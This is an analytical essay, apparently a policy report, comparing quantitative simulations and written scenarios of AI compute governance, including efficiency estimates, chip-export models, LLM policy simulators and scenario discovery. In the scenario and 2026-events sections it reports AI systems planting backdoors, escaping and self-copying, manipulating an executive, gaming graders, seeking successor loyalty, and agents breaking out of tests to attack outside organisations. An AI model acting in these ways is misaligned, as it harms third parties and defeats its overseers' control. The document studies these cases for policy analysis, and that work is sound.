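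One partial remedy is to build several models with different structures. Gan reports results for ten versions of his equation for safety research. In his main version, a lab that starts with a year of safety work can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. In a variant where safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff but only half of what it learns carries over to later systems, the lab would need an initial pause of at least 35.5 months to stay under the risk ceiling, while the deadline allows a delay of only 12 months.

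Comparing models by different people is a better test than comparing versions of one author's model, which all leave out whatever that author didn't think of. Agreement between different people's models is still weaker evidence than it looks if the models share data, as Kumar and Manning's and Epoch AI's counts of AI models do.

### Three times a year or sixty

Algorithmic efficiency, for example, is uncertain in both its value and its structure. Modellers usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher and not the Barnett who led the study of media harms, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The faster the progress, the sooner developers can train dangerous models below a legal cap or on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible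 if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

The low estimates mostly come from pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the 2024 estimate, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that estimate, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, which is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the yearly reduction at about three- to fourfold.

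The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses AI models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60-fold a year, while the median slope gives 16-fold. This nearly fourfold difference comes from the choice of average, since the data and the lines are the same. The paper's forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

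Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get 6-fold. They combine the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, C, and assume that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that is about 6.

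To estimate k, Ho and colleagues need sets of AI models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They found three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The first two give 5-fold and 4-fold progress a year, and the third gives 20-fold. They are suspicious of the third set but have no strong reason to exclude it. Much of the upper end of their range, which runs from 1 to 50, therefore comes from four models.

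*The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys this literature and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 across the estimates. It gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and notes that this guess might change from day to day.

An invented example shows what this does to a policy comparison. Suppose a dangerous AI model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and governments want to delay the day when a hidden project can train one. Policy A is strict chip inspections, which hold hidden projects to 10²⁴ FLOP. Policy B is looser inspections, which let them reach 10²⁵, plus a ban on research into better algorithms that works for a year and then collapses. If e is the yearly efficiency gain, the delays in years are

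A: 3 / log₁₀(e)

B: 1 + 2 / log₁₀(e)

| Yearly efficiency gain | 3-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold | 20-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay under policy A | 6.3 years | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Delay under policy B | 5.2 years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A is better if the gain, e, is below 10-fold, and B is better if it's above. If the target is a delay of at least two years, both policies meet it at 20-fold, but only B does at 60-fold. An analyst who drew e from a distribution with a median of 10 would find that each policy does better in half of the runs. More runs wouldn't show which policy is better, because the uncertainty is about the value of e.

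Using a single value of e may also be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments with small AI models in which efficiency gains grew with training compute. A decade of progress could improve efficiency only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give, but about 20,000-fold at the frontier. If something similar holds at larger scales, policy A has a benefit that the formula omits, because keeping hidden projects small would also reduce what they gain from better algorithms. With 5-fold progress at 10²⁴ FLOP and 10-fold progress at 10²⁵, A would delay a hidden project by 4.3 years, and B would still delay it by three.

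That isn't strong enough evidence to choose A. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to a 10²³ FLOP run means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues assume that progress is the same at every scale because they don't have enough data to test that assumption.

### Does precision mislead or clarify?

Critics of these models say that putting a precise number on a vague idea makes the idea look settled. For example, the argument that pauses get harder to enforce as compute grows sounds like a measurement when it is stated as "the agreement lasts 18.9 months."

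*Additional research for Plan A*, from the team behind *AI 2040*, calls its modelling of covert projects a "current best guess" and says that many team members had different intuitions. The published interval for how many chips China could hide, 0.1% to 1.4%, doesn't show how far apart those members were. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discloses that an earlier paper's growth rate for software researchers, 110% a year, came from calibration and not from counting researchers. It also sets the low end of one of its own ranges by mirroring the high end. The next modeller to copy these figures may well leave out how they were produced.

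The usual reply, which the AI Safety Camp team also gives, is that precision exposes assumptions that words would hide. Research on algorithmic efficiency supports this. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's survey had earlier published a model that treated all labs as having equally good software at any given time. Because this assumption was explicit in the equations, Whitfill could work out that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, which the researcher calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At the slowest rate, threefold progress a year would become about 1.1-fold.

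Later work suggests this was a bad assumption. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need for a given capability differs up to 61-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the study period. The weaker claim that algorithms were improving quickly would have needed much less correction.

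Precision helps people who read the equations but can mislead people who see only the result. For the second group, a modeller could report the crossover, the point at which a different policy becomes better, instead of the score. "Policy A is better if efficiency improves less than 10-fold a year" is more informative to a minister than "policy A delays a hidden project by 3.9 years", and it's harder to mistake for a forecast.

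### Simulating governments with language models

Decisions like Beijing's refusal of the H200 are hard to model with equations. Some researchers therefore have a language model play each government or company. They give it a description of the actor and a proposed policy, then ask how the actor would respond. The answers tend to sound plausible, which makes them easy to trust without checking. *GPS-Bench* cites a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

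*GPS-Bench*, released in September 2026, compares models' predictions with what happened. Its team collected 1,233 AI laws and other policy documents. The models could train only on material from before 2024 and were tested on later policies with the outcomes removed. They had to predict whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one.

Predictions of whether a bill will pass are hard to score fairly because only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in the team's congressional data became law. Predicting failure every time would be about 97% accurate, so the team uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on adopted and failed measures. A language model given only the bill scores 0.80, while a rule based only on jurisdiction scores 0.86. Giving the model information about earlier events raises its score to 0.89, just three points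 above the rule.

Simulating the actors separately made predictions of help or harm worse. A single request covering every actor scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after exchanging messages for three rounds. Training a small language model on past records raised its score on another set of cases from 0.60 to 0.72.

These simulators also do badly on basic stability checks. More detailed profiles of the actors' interests improved the predictions of two language models but lowered a third model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. On the smallest test, repeating identical requests changed a fifth of the predictions, even with the randomness setting at zero.

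Hiding later events from a language model is difficult too, since it may have read about them in training. The team's main predictor avoids this problem for events after September 2021, when its training data ends. But to test how well it predicts whether measures pass, the team also needs measures that clearly failed after that date, and it found only three. The team has recorded predictions for 68 pending measures and can score them after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

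*GPS-Bench* comes closest to compute policy in a case study of the 2022 American chip export controls, with 13 simulated actors. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined an American actor with a Chinese one. When the team told them to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions joined American and Chinese actors, so the result depended on the instructions. The simulated Chinese government treated the controls as a reason to become self-reliant, as the real one did. But the language models had training data up to about 2024, so they may have reproduced known events rather than predicted them. The case study isn't scored, and no part of the benchmark requires an estimate of a quantity such as the number of chips that reach China.

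### A simulator that looks for side effects

*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) tests whether a simulator can predict a policy's side effects. Its benchmark covers 96 real policies in eight fields, from housing to finance. For each policy, the simulator must flag likely side effects and choose whether to implement, modify, pilot or block it. The simulator applies fixed rules to coded variables, such as the risk that firms will game a policy, and doesn't use a language model.

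The simulator beat a risk register, which is a structured list of what could go wrong, in 87 of 96 paired comparisons. Its average score was 0.945, against 0.838 for the register. But it picked the right action less often than a method based on causal loops, in 84 cases against 91. Shu therefore treats the choice of action as a separate and unsolved problem.

The 87 wins are also less impressive than they sound. Finding side effects counts for 42% of the score, more than any other component. In a separate audit, the simulator found every important side effect, but only because it flagged all seven types for every policy. Only 42% of its warnings concerned an important side effect, about the same as for the risk register. When Shu limited it to two warnings per policy, 79% were right, but it missed about a quarter of the important side effects. The variables the simulator reads also closely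 match the side effects it has to find, and no independent experts have checked the coding. Shu says the results are not a field validation.

The benchmark's eight fields don't include chip exports or arms control, and it doesn't test predictions of amounts. Like *GPS-Bench*, it can't show whether a simulator would correctly estimate a rival's share of compute or the chance of finding a covert project. A test for compute policy could withhold everything after January 2026 and have the simulator estimate how many H200s Nvidia would sell to China by April, for which the correct answer would be about zero.

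## Which futures do the simulations miss that written scenarios bring out?

The chip-export models calculated correctly but gave wrong results for the H200 because they had no variable for whether the Chinese government would allow the imports. Someone writing the same future as a story may notice this sooner, because they have to describe how the chips get through Chinese customs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, calls this kind of check "scenario scrutiny". In an August 2026 interview on Lawfare's podcast, he said that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone spells out the steps involved.

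Four sets of scenarios are detailed enough to compare with the models. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025) as a forecast and *AI 2040* as a recommendation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes of the AI competition between the US and China. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, follows five futures from mid-2025 and gives each two endings.

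### Actors who aren't on the list

A simulation starts with a list of actors, such as two countries or 80 firms, and normally keeps the same list throughout. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model early in 2027. The theft gives a second country a frontier model, but it wouldn't show up in a count of chips because no chips have moved. In CFG's arms-race future, China also steals American models, with help from an insider. It catches up in capability by June 2027 but struggles to run the stolen models efficiently on its own hardware, so its shortage of chips still matters after the theft.

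The policy itself can also create new powers. In one of CFG's endings, the EU and several neutral countries send inspectors to police a truce between the US and China. Each crisis gives the inspectors more authority, until the EU argues that it needs its own advanced AI to understand what it is monitoring. The US and China agree, and then have to decide who will inspect the EU. Models of detection represent inspectors as a probability of finding something, so they can't show inspectors developing ambitions of their own.

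Written scenarios can also show actors leaving a jurisdiction. In another of CFG's futures, the US restricts open models, the EU responds with surprise audits and higher penalties, and two large American AI companies suspend operations in Europe. The others start to follow in 2028. A regulator who wanted at most 100 AI models above a threshold might meet that target only because the companies had left.

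### Policies that don't last

Most of the simulations apply a policy on the first day and keep it until the last. In CFG's "unstable pause", the US and China agree not to let companies release more capable models, though both countries continue internal development. In 2031 the head of the leading American company persuades a new president to allow a twelve-month pilot for government science. China allows its own pilot within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a sprint. Neither country has formally left the agreement, so a simulation that tracks only whether the agreement is in force could still show that it is.

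A new technique can also raise questions that the signatories never settled. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from fairly little data. The technique would be worth a great deal of money, but the case for a system's safety rests on tests done before release, and a system that keeps learning could pick up dangerous abilities afterwards. The governments then have to decide whether to allow continual learning.

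*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's authors, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If the risk is constant, it is 6.7% a year, and an agreement meant to last ten years would last 7.2 years on average. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the START nuclear treaties, which broke down after thirty years, as a precedent. A simulation that assumes the agreement always lasts its full term will overstate the delay.

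### Sudden shocks

Models that change every quantity gradually have trouble representing wars. In CFG's "hot war" ending, China invades Taiwan in 2028, and explosions destroy the factories of the island's leading chipmaker. If a war destroyed 90% of the American supply in the Institute for Progress's export model and left Chinese factories undamaged, the American advantage in new chips would fall from 31 times to about 3 times. A target of a tenfold American advantage would then be out of reach, even though the export rules discussed earlier had not changed.

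A shock can also change policy far more than its direct damage would suggest. In CFG's "Diplomacy" future, an AI agent called Nova escapes from its developer and steals about $140,000, mostly through phishing. A loss that small would barely change the results of a model that added up harm in dollars. In the story, the US president calls for a pause on new deployments and governments hastily arrange a summit, because people can imagine what a more capable system would do. The AI Safety Camp team's model uses a smooth "incident rate" instead of such scandals, so it would spread the political response over years.

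### AI systems that act for themselves

In nearly all the models described so far, AI is a quantity that people increase, restrict or steal, but in the scenario of Nova's escape, the AI itself acts. While helping engineers improve security, Nova secretly leaves itself ways into the company's systems. Months later, when a user keeps pressing it for quick profits from cryptocurrency, it finds one of these openings, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. Nova's developer hasn't evaded a threshold and nobody has hidden any chips, so an agreement could meet its target for hidden compute throughout.

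In *AI 2027*, the leading company gives its most advanced system the job of building a safe successor, and the system tries to make the successor loyal to itself instead. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the scenario's endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Gan's equation, the productivity of safety research is uncertain and can be low but never negative, so more compute always adds to safety knowledge. This excludes futures in which AI systems do the research and some of them sabotage it, so that more compute could make the next system less safe.

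In CFG's "Take-off" future, the US president asks the leading company to release its most powerful AI system, Pantheon, and the chief executive resists until Pantheon changes his mind. An economist could write a rule for how a chief executive weighs profit against risk, but it would be of little use if the AI system were choosing what he believed about both.

### Progress that doesn't follow the chips

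In CFG's "Plateau" future, developers train models with well over 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, but they run short of good data, and their AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them. The leading company then takes a risk on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better and investors pull out, while in the other it works and rivals soon copy the method. The run puts the model above the threshold in both endings, so counting covered models wouldn't show whether it led to an AI winter or a breakthrough.

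A rival can also gain capability by copying. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028, despite China's weak chip production. Chinese companies rent chips abroad and benefit from looser American export rules. A careful count of chips could include both. The companies also use "distillation attacks", in which they collect an American model's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts and use them to train a copy. In the favourable scenario, the US has closed these routes and leads by 12 to 24 months.

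Anthropic argues that compute still matters, because developers need it to discover better algorithms and even to distil another company's models. That is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping Chinese competitors from copying its models. Its two scenarios also read more like an argument for its preferred policies than an exploration of possible futures. In one, the US adopts those policies and wins, and in the other it fails to adopt them and nearly loses. Neither scenario considers that the US might tighten its controls and China might catch up anyway.

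### The chips that pile up during a slowdown

In *AI 2040*, compute grows while governments restrict progress in algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to halting a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. If the agreement behind the restrictions fails, developers could redirect the chips to the research it had prevented.

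Davidson's calculation has three steps:

1. The world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040.
2. Ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. He takes this figure from the AI Futures Project.
3. An explosion would therefore go 5² = 25 times faster if the agreement failed in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster if it failed in 2040.

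An explosion that would have lasted a year without the agreement would then take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Banned algorithms also accumulate, because companies may research and must publish techniques that the agreement forbids them to use. A country that broke the agreement could use them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an explosion, giving each a reason to act before the others do.

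Delay is a poor measure of this danger. In a simplified example, an unrestricted explosion starts at the beginning of 2030 and takes a year, so superintelligence arrives at the beginning of 2031. One policy pauses algorithms while chips accumulate, and the other also freezes the stock of chips. Both fail at the start of the year shown:

| | Chips accumulate | Chip stock frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, if the policy fails in 2033 | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
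| Delay, if it fails in 2040 | 9.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Time left to react, if it fails in 2033 | 15 days | 1 year |
| Time left to react, if it fails in 2040 | 14 hours | 1 year |

With a target of five years' delay, both policies fail in 2033 and pass in 2040, so they get the same score. Their average delay differs by only a year, because a faster explosion can bring superintelligence forward by at most the year the explosion would otherwise have taken. But a government that needs a month to respond would have time to do so under only one of the policies. Compute can accumulate during a pause in Gan's models, but this is partly a benefit there because the lab then gets through the most dangerous levels faster.

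The 14-hour estimate may be too pessimistic. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research takes time however much compute is available, for example when an experiment needs a week to produce a result. If 5% of the original year was such waiting, the explosion would take at least 18 days. Applying Davidson's speed-ups to the rest gives 32 days in 2033 and 19 in 2040. Both are much slower than 14 hours, but still alarmingly fast for governments.

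How much the stockpile matters also depends on what would have happened without an agreement. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the agreement could create a new danger.

### What the scenario's authors reply

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem when it wrote the scenario, and its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless the rival country keeps sending encrypted messages. If one country breaks the agreement, the other can stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Both would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", divided roughly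 as the world's compute was before the agreement.

Davidson doubts that the rival would detect a violation within days, or could destroy the chips before the cheater defended them. He worries most that the rival would choose not to attack. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks could also stop it from destroying the cheater's data centres, since it would lose its own too. China would have particular reason to hesitate, because its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. The attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm catastrophic.

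*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, concedes that an unprotected stockpile of chips could easily leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all. It still defends building the chips because covert projects can't copy them as they can algorithms. Extra compute also lets developers accept a "safety tax" by choosing a less efficient design because it is easier to monitor. Putting the data centres in distant places is supposed to make the chips' destruction likely without a battle, since a country that couldn't defend them would wreck them as it left rather than let its rival seize them.

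The co-author also calls slowdown time "quite an imperfect proxy" for safety, and gives these personal estimates of the chance of a great future:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of *AI 2040*'s plan, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of a crude slowdown using compute caps | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

A score for delay would be the same for both slowdowns. The 95% seems to exclude the collapse, which has about even odds in the same essay. If a failed agreement were no better than no slowdown, the plan's overall chance would be about 58%. Davidson worries that failure could be worse than no slowdown.

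Davidson would instead freeze the hardware and let algorithms improve slowly. He accepts that this would leak more to covert projects and might favour designs whose reasoning is harder to read. He would still start with the hardware freeze, because governments could easily add chips later if it failed, whereas persuading them to destroy valuable chips would be very difficult. The AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, proposes writing a version of the scenario that limits compute instead of algorithms, and says this would also be easier to enforce. The same post estimates a sixfold slowdown from having a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applies when compute grows, a year-long explosion would take between two hours and two and a half days in 2040.

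### Scenarios with people in the roles

Players in a role-played exercise can try moves the designers didn't expect, whereas a written scenario contains only the moves its writers thought of. The best-documented example for AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies, choose policies and research priorities, and negotiate while facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

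Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements that proved fragile. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The simulations leave out much the same events. Because these events also arose in the games, they are harder to dismiss as plot devices in *AI 2027* or CFG's stories.

Forty-three games still can't provide the probabilities missing from a simulation. Even if they were a random sample of possible futures, the estimated probability of an event that happened in half of them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. They aren't a random sample, because the same designers wrote the rules and many outcomes depended on a facilitator's ruling. The players also didn't have to face voters or shareholders afterwards. The lessons are therefore observations by experienced facilitators, which are better evidence that something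 could happen than of how often it would.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing *AI 2027*. What players did in those exercises could have shaped what the scenario's writers considered plausible, so the scenario and the exercises are not independent evidence.

### What actually happened in 2025 and 2026

Three recent events allow a rough check of the scenarios. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Framework, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

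| Scenarios | Framework withdrawn | Agents outside their tests | Labs' own pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | No | Partly | Partly |
| CFG | Stories begin afterwards | Mostly | Partly |
| Anthropic | Published afterwards | No | No |
| *AI 2040* | Published afterwards | Published the same month | No |

Only *AI 2027* was written early enough to anticipate the framework's withdrawal, but in its story American export controls stay in place. Kumar and Manning's projection shows why such events matter to modellers. The withdrawal in May 2025 did not make their count of AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP any less accurate, but the framework no longer applied to any of those models.

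CFG's scenario came closest to the real escape of AI agents. Its system, Nova, gets out in late 2027, more than a year later than the real agents did, and from a commercial product instead of a test. CFG also imagined a single system that copied itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In *AI 2027*, the disloyal system mostly works inside its own company.

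Anthropic's scenarios give AI systems no independent role, although they date from only two months before the attack. By then, Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations during evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July.

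The written scenarios anticipated the 2026 pauses only in part. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down after its researchers catch an AI system deceiving them, and in CFG's "Diplomacy" future a safety-minded company calls for a ban on models above a certain capability. In both, alarming behaviour leads to restraint. But the actual pauses came earlier, lasted weeks and didn't wait for a treaty. In *AI 2040*, nothing important happens before the US and China reach an agreement. On 3 August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its pause, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this was possibly a mistake. Gan's model of competing labs would also have trouble reproducing the pause, because its labs know the danger from the start and never get bad news.

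CFG's matches with real events should count for less because, with ten varied endings, some were likely to resemble what happened. The "Plateau" scenario has not matched events well so far. It has progress levelling off by late 2026, whereas Anthropic reports that with one of its new models, Firefox fixed more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025.

The scenarios also miss some of the same futures as the simulations. None of CFG's or Anthropic's scenarios has Beijing refusing American chips. Anthropic's unfavourable scenario has China importing them under licence, although it appeared the month after the US commerce secretary confirmed that there had been no such sales. In *AI 2040*, according to *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally, so the scenario can't show how American mistakes would affect the agreement. *A short summary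 of AI 2040 Plan A* regrets that the scenario also says little about progress being slower than its authors expect.

### Which gaps can a modeller fill?

A modeller can add many of these futures to a simulation with just one more variable, such as a yearly chance that an agreement collapses or a small yearly chance of a war that cuts off chip supplies. For the stockpile problem, the main change is to report both the delay and how long an explosion would last if the policy failed in a given year.

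A simulation can represent theft as a random jump in a rival's capability. In Gan's model of a pause, a cheating follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower also had a 3% chance each month of stealing the leader's model, the chance of a theft within those 12 months would be 31%. Nobody knows whether 3% is right, but the modeller could find out how high the figure must be before a different policy does better.

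Other futures require changing the model's list of variables. In CFG's story, inspectors become a third power. To simulate this, a modeller has to write the inspectors' goals before the run starts, so the results can show how ambitious inspectors behave but not that inspectors might become ambitious in the first place. A modeller could also include a chance that governments disagree about a new technique, such as continual learning, but the governments' decision would depend on what the technique does and how they read the agreement, neither of which is a number. Adding a general "surprise" variable would widen the range of results without showing which policy copes better, because a policy that copes well with a war may do nothing about an AI system that deceives its makers.

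An agent-based model could easily include AI systems that act for themselves, but someone would have to write their decision rules. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. A modeller in June 2026 would more likely have given them a motive such as money or stealing the answers, and would then have tested policies against the wrong behaviour.

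## Can written scenarios and simulations be combined?

Written scenarios and simulations can be combined. A writer has to decide what happens at specific moments, such as when Nvidia's chips reach Chinese customs, and a modeller can check whether a covert project in the story has enough chips for what it achieves. Water and climate researchers have combined the two since the late 1990s, mainly through two procedures. In story-and-simulation, they write stories first and use models to correct them. In scenario discovery, they run a model first, then write stories about the cases in which a policy fails. Nobody seems to have applied either procedure in full to compute policy.

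### Starting from the story

Alcamo (2008), in *The SAS Approach*, distils story-and-simulation from several large environmental studies. One was the World Water Vision, which set out to describe the world's fresh water in 2025. Alcamo sat on its scenario panel, and the work went roughly like this:

1. The panel, made up of 17 technical experts and stakeholders, wrote a rough storyline.
2. The team used its best judgement to turn the storyline into numbers that a model could take as inputs, such as population growth.
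3. Modellers calculated water use and checked whether the storyline's claims about water fitted its claims about population and the economy.
4. The writers updated the storyline to match the results.
5. After repeating the cycle twice, the organisers put the scenarios online, discussed them at regional meetings and worked the comments into the final storylines.

The numbers can also matter more than the storylines. Climate models need figures for future emissions, and the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, uses storylines mainly to explain those figures. Six modelling teams turned four storylines into 40 scenarios and gave none of them a probability.

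For compute policy, a round might start with a story in which a hidden Chinese project, using 1% of the country's compute, catches up with a paused American leader in a year. In Gan's model of a pause, catching up takes 36 months even if the leader's algorithms leak. The writer could move the date back, or have spies steal the leader's AI model. Gan's equations don't include theft, so the modeller would have to add it as a small monthly chance, which would show the writer that the plot depends partly on luck.

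Turning words into numbers is probably the weakest step. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), people can read the same storyline in different but equally plausible ways. A "region", for example, could be a group of countries or part of a single country. To deal with this, Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging uncertainty concepts across narratives and simulations in environmental scenarios*, asked workshop participants what range of numbers they meant by a phrase such as "high increase". They represented the answers as a triangle, with a weight of 1 at the group's median, falling in straight lines to 0 at its lowest and highest values. They then took the triangle's centre of gravity, which is the average of the three values.

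If a story has chip smuggling "rise sharply" and the participants' values range from 20% to 120% with a median of 40%, the model's input is 60%. If one participant had said 300%, the input would be 120%, even with the same median. The method keeps outliers on purpose, but a modeller should probably check how much one person affects the result.

*European participatory scenario development* reports that the values changed strongly from one round to the next, and recommends at least two rounds, preferably three.

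A model can check only the parts of a story that it covers, a problem that Kosow (2015) raises in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* and that more rounds can't fix. A chip-export model with no customs variable, for example, wouldn't have exposed anything wrong with a story in which the H200s passed easily into China. Kosow also cites a later reconstruction of the IPCC's storylines, which found that their internal consistency varied widely and that the set left out several fully consistent futures. SEI, an environmental research institute, adds that the procedure seems to assume a model already exists. For many compute policies, someone would have to build one first.

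### Starting from the failures

Scenario discovery came out of RAND's work on robust decision making. Groves and Lempert applied a forerunner of the method to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007), and Bryant and Lempert set out the method itself in 2010. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the usual steps. The analyst varies all the uncertain inputs over many runs and marks the runs of interest, such as those in which a policy misses its target. An algorithm then searches for simple conditions that those runs share, and a writer can turn these into a story.

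As an invented example, take a verified cap that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose an AI model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would be dangerous. The metric is how long before such a run could start that inspectors find a covert project, and the target is anything above zero. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP keeps about 260,000 H100s busy for 90 days. If the project has N hidden H100-equivalents, and better algorithms cut the compute it needs by a factor of e each year, it can start after

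log(260,000 / N) / log(e) years

Three parameters vary. N is 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000; e is 3, 6 or 20; and the inspectors take six months, one year or two years to find the site. That makes 27 runs, whereas a real study might have thousands. These are the years until the project can start:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 3-fold yearly gain | 6-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.06 | 3.10 | 1.86 |
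| 10,000 | 2.97 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The cap misses its target when the project can start before the inspectors find it, which happens in 10 of the 27 runs. With 10,000 chips and a 6-fold gain, for instance, it happens only if the inspectors take two years to find the project.

The most widely used algorithm for finding what those 10 runs have in common is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with every run and peels away one slice at a time, picking the slice whose removal most increases the share of misses among the runs that remain. Those runs form a "box". Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, defines three measures of a box's quality:

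- **Coverage** is the share of all the misses that fall inside the box.
- **Density** is the share of the runs inside the box that are misses.
- **Interpretability** is the number of parameters that the box restricts, and fewer is better.

Peeling the 27 runs gives:

| Box | Runs | Misses | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27 | 10 | 100% | 37% |
| At least 10,000 hidden chips | 18 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
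| 100,000 hidden chips | 9 | 7 | 70% | 78% |
| 100,000 hidden chips, at least a year to find them | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

Each peel raises density and lowers coverage, so someone has to choose where to stop. The last box is easy to explain but leaves out four misses. A search of the remaining runs could find another box, in which algorithms improve 20-fold a year and inspectors take two years. This box adds two runs, both misses, and raises total coverage to 80%.

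With so few runs, a condition can also look important by chance. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, a guide to the method, recommends repeating the search on different samples of runs and estimating how likely the algorithm was to pick each condition by chance. In the final peel above, six runs drawn at random from the nine would all be misses one time in 12, so an analyst couldn't be sure from these runs alone that detection time matters.

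Real boxes can be much harder to explain. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial that follows Bryant and Lempert's work, uses 882 runs, 89 of them of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But the box restricts six parameters, and few ministers would remember a story with six conditions.

Boxes also fit some failures badly. In the example, faster algorithms make up for fewer chips, so the boundary between success and failure slopes, but a box's sides are parallel to the axes. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can cut at an angle on artificial data with known shapes and found that it did no better than the established ones.

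### What the writer adds

In the main failure region, 100,000 chips stay hidden for at least a year. A site that size draws about 100 megawatts, so the writer has to explain why nobody finds it. Perhaps the inspectors wrongly accuse a factory owner of hiding chips, and the government expels them for a year in protest. While they are away, officials close a declared data centre, supposedly for repairs, and move its chips elsewhere.

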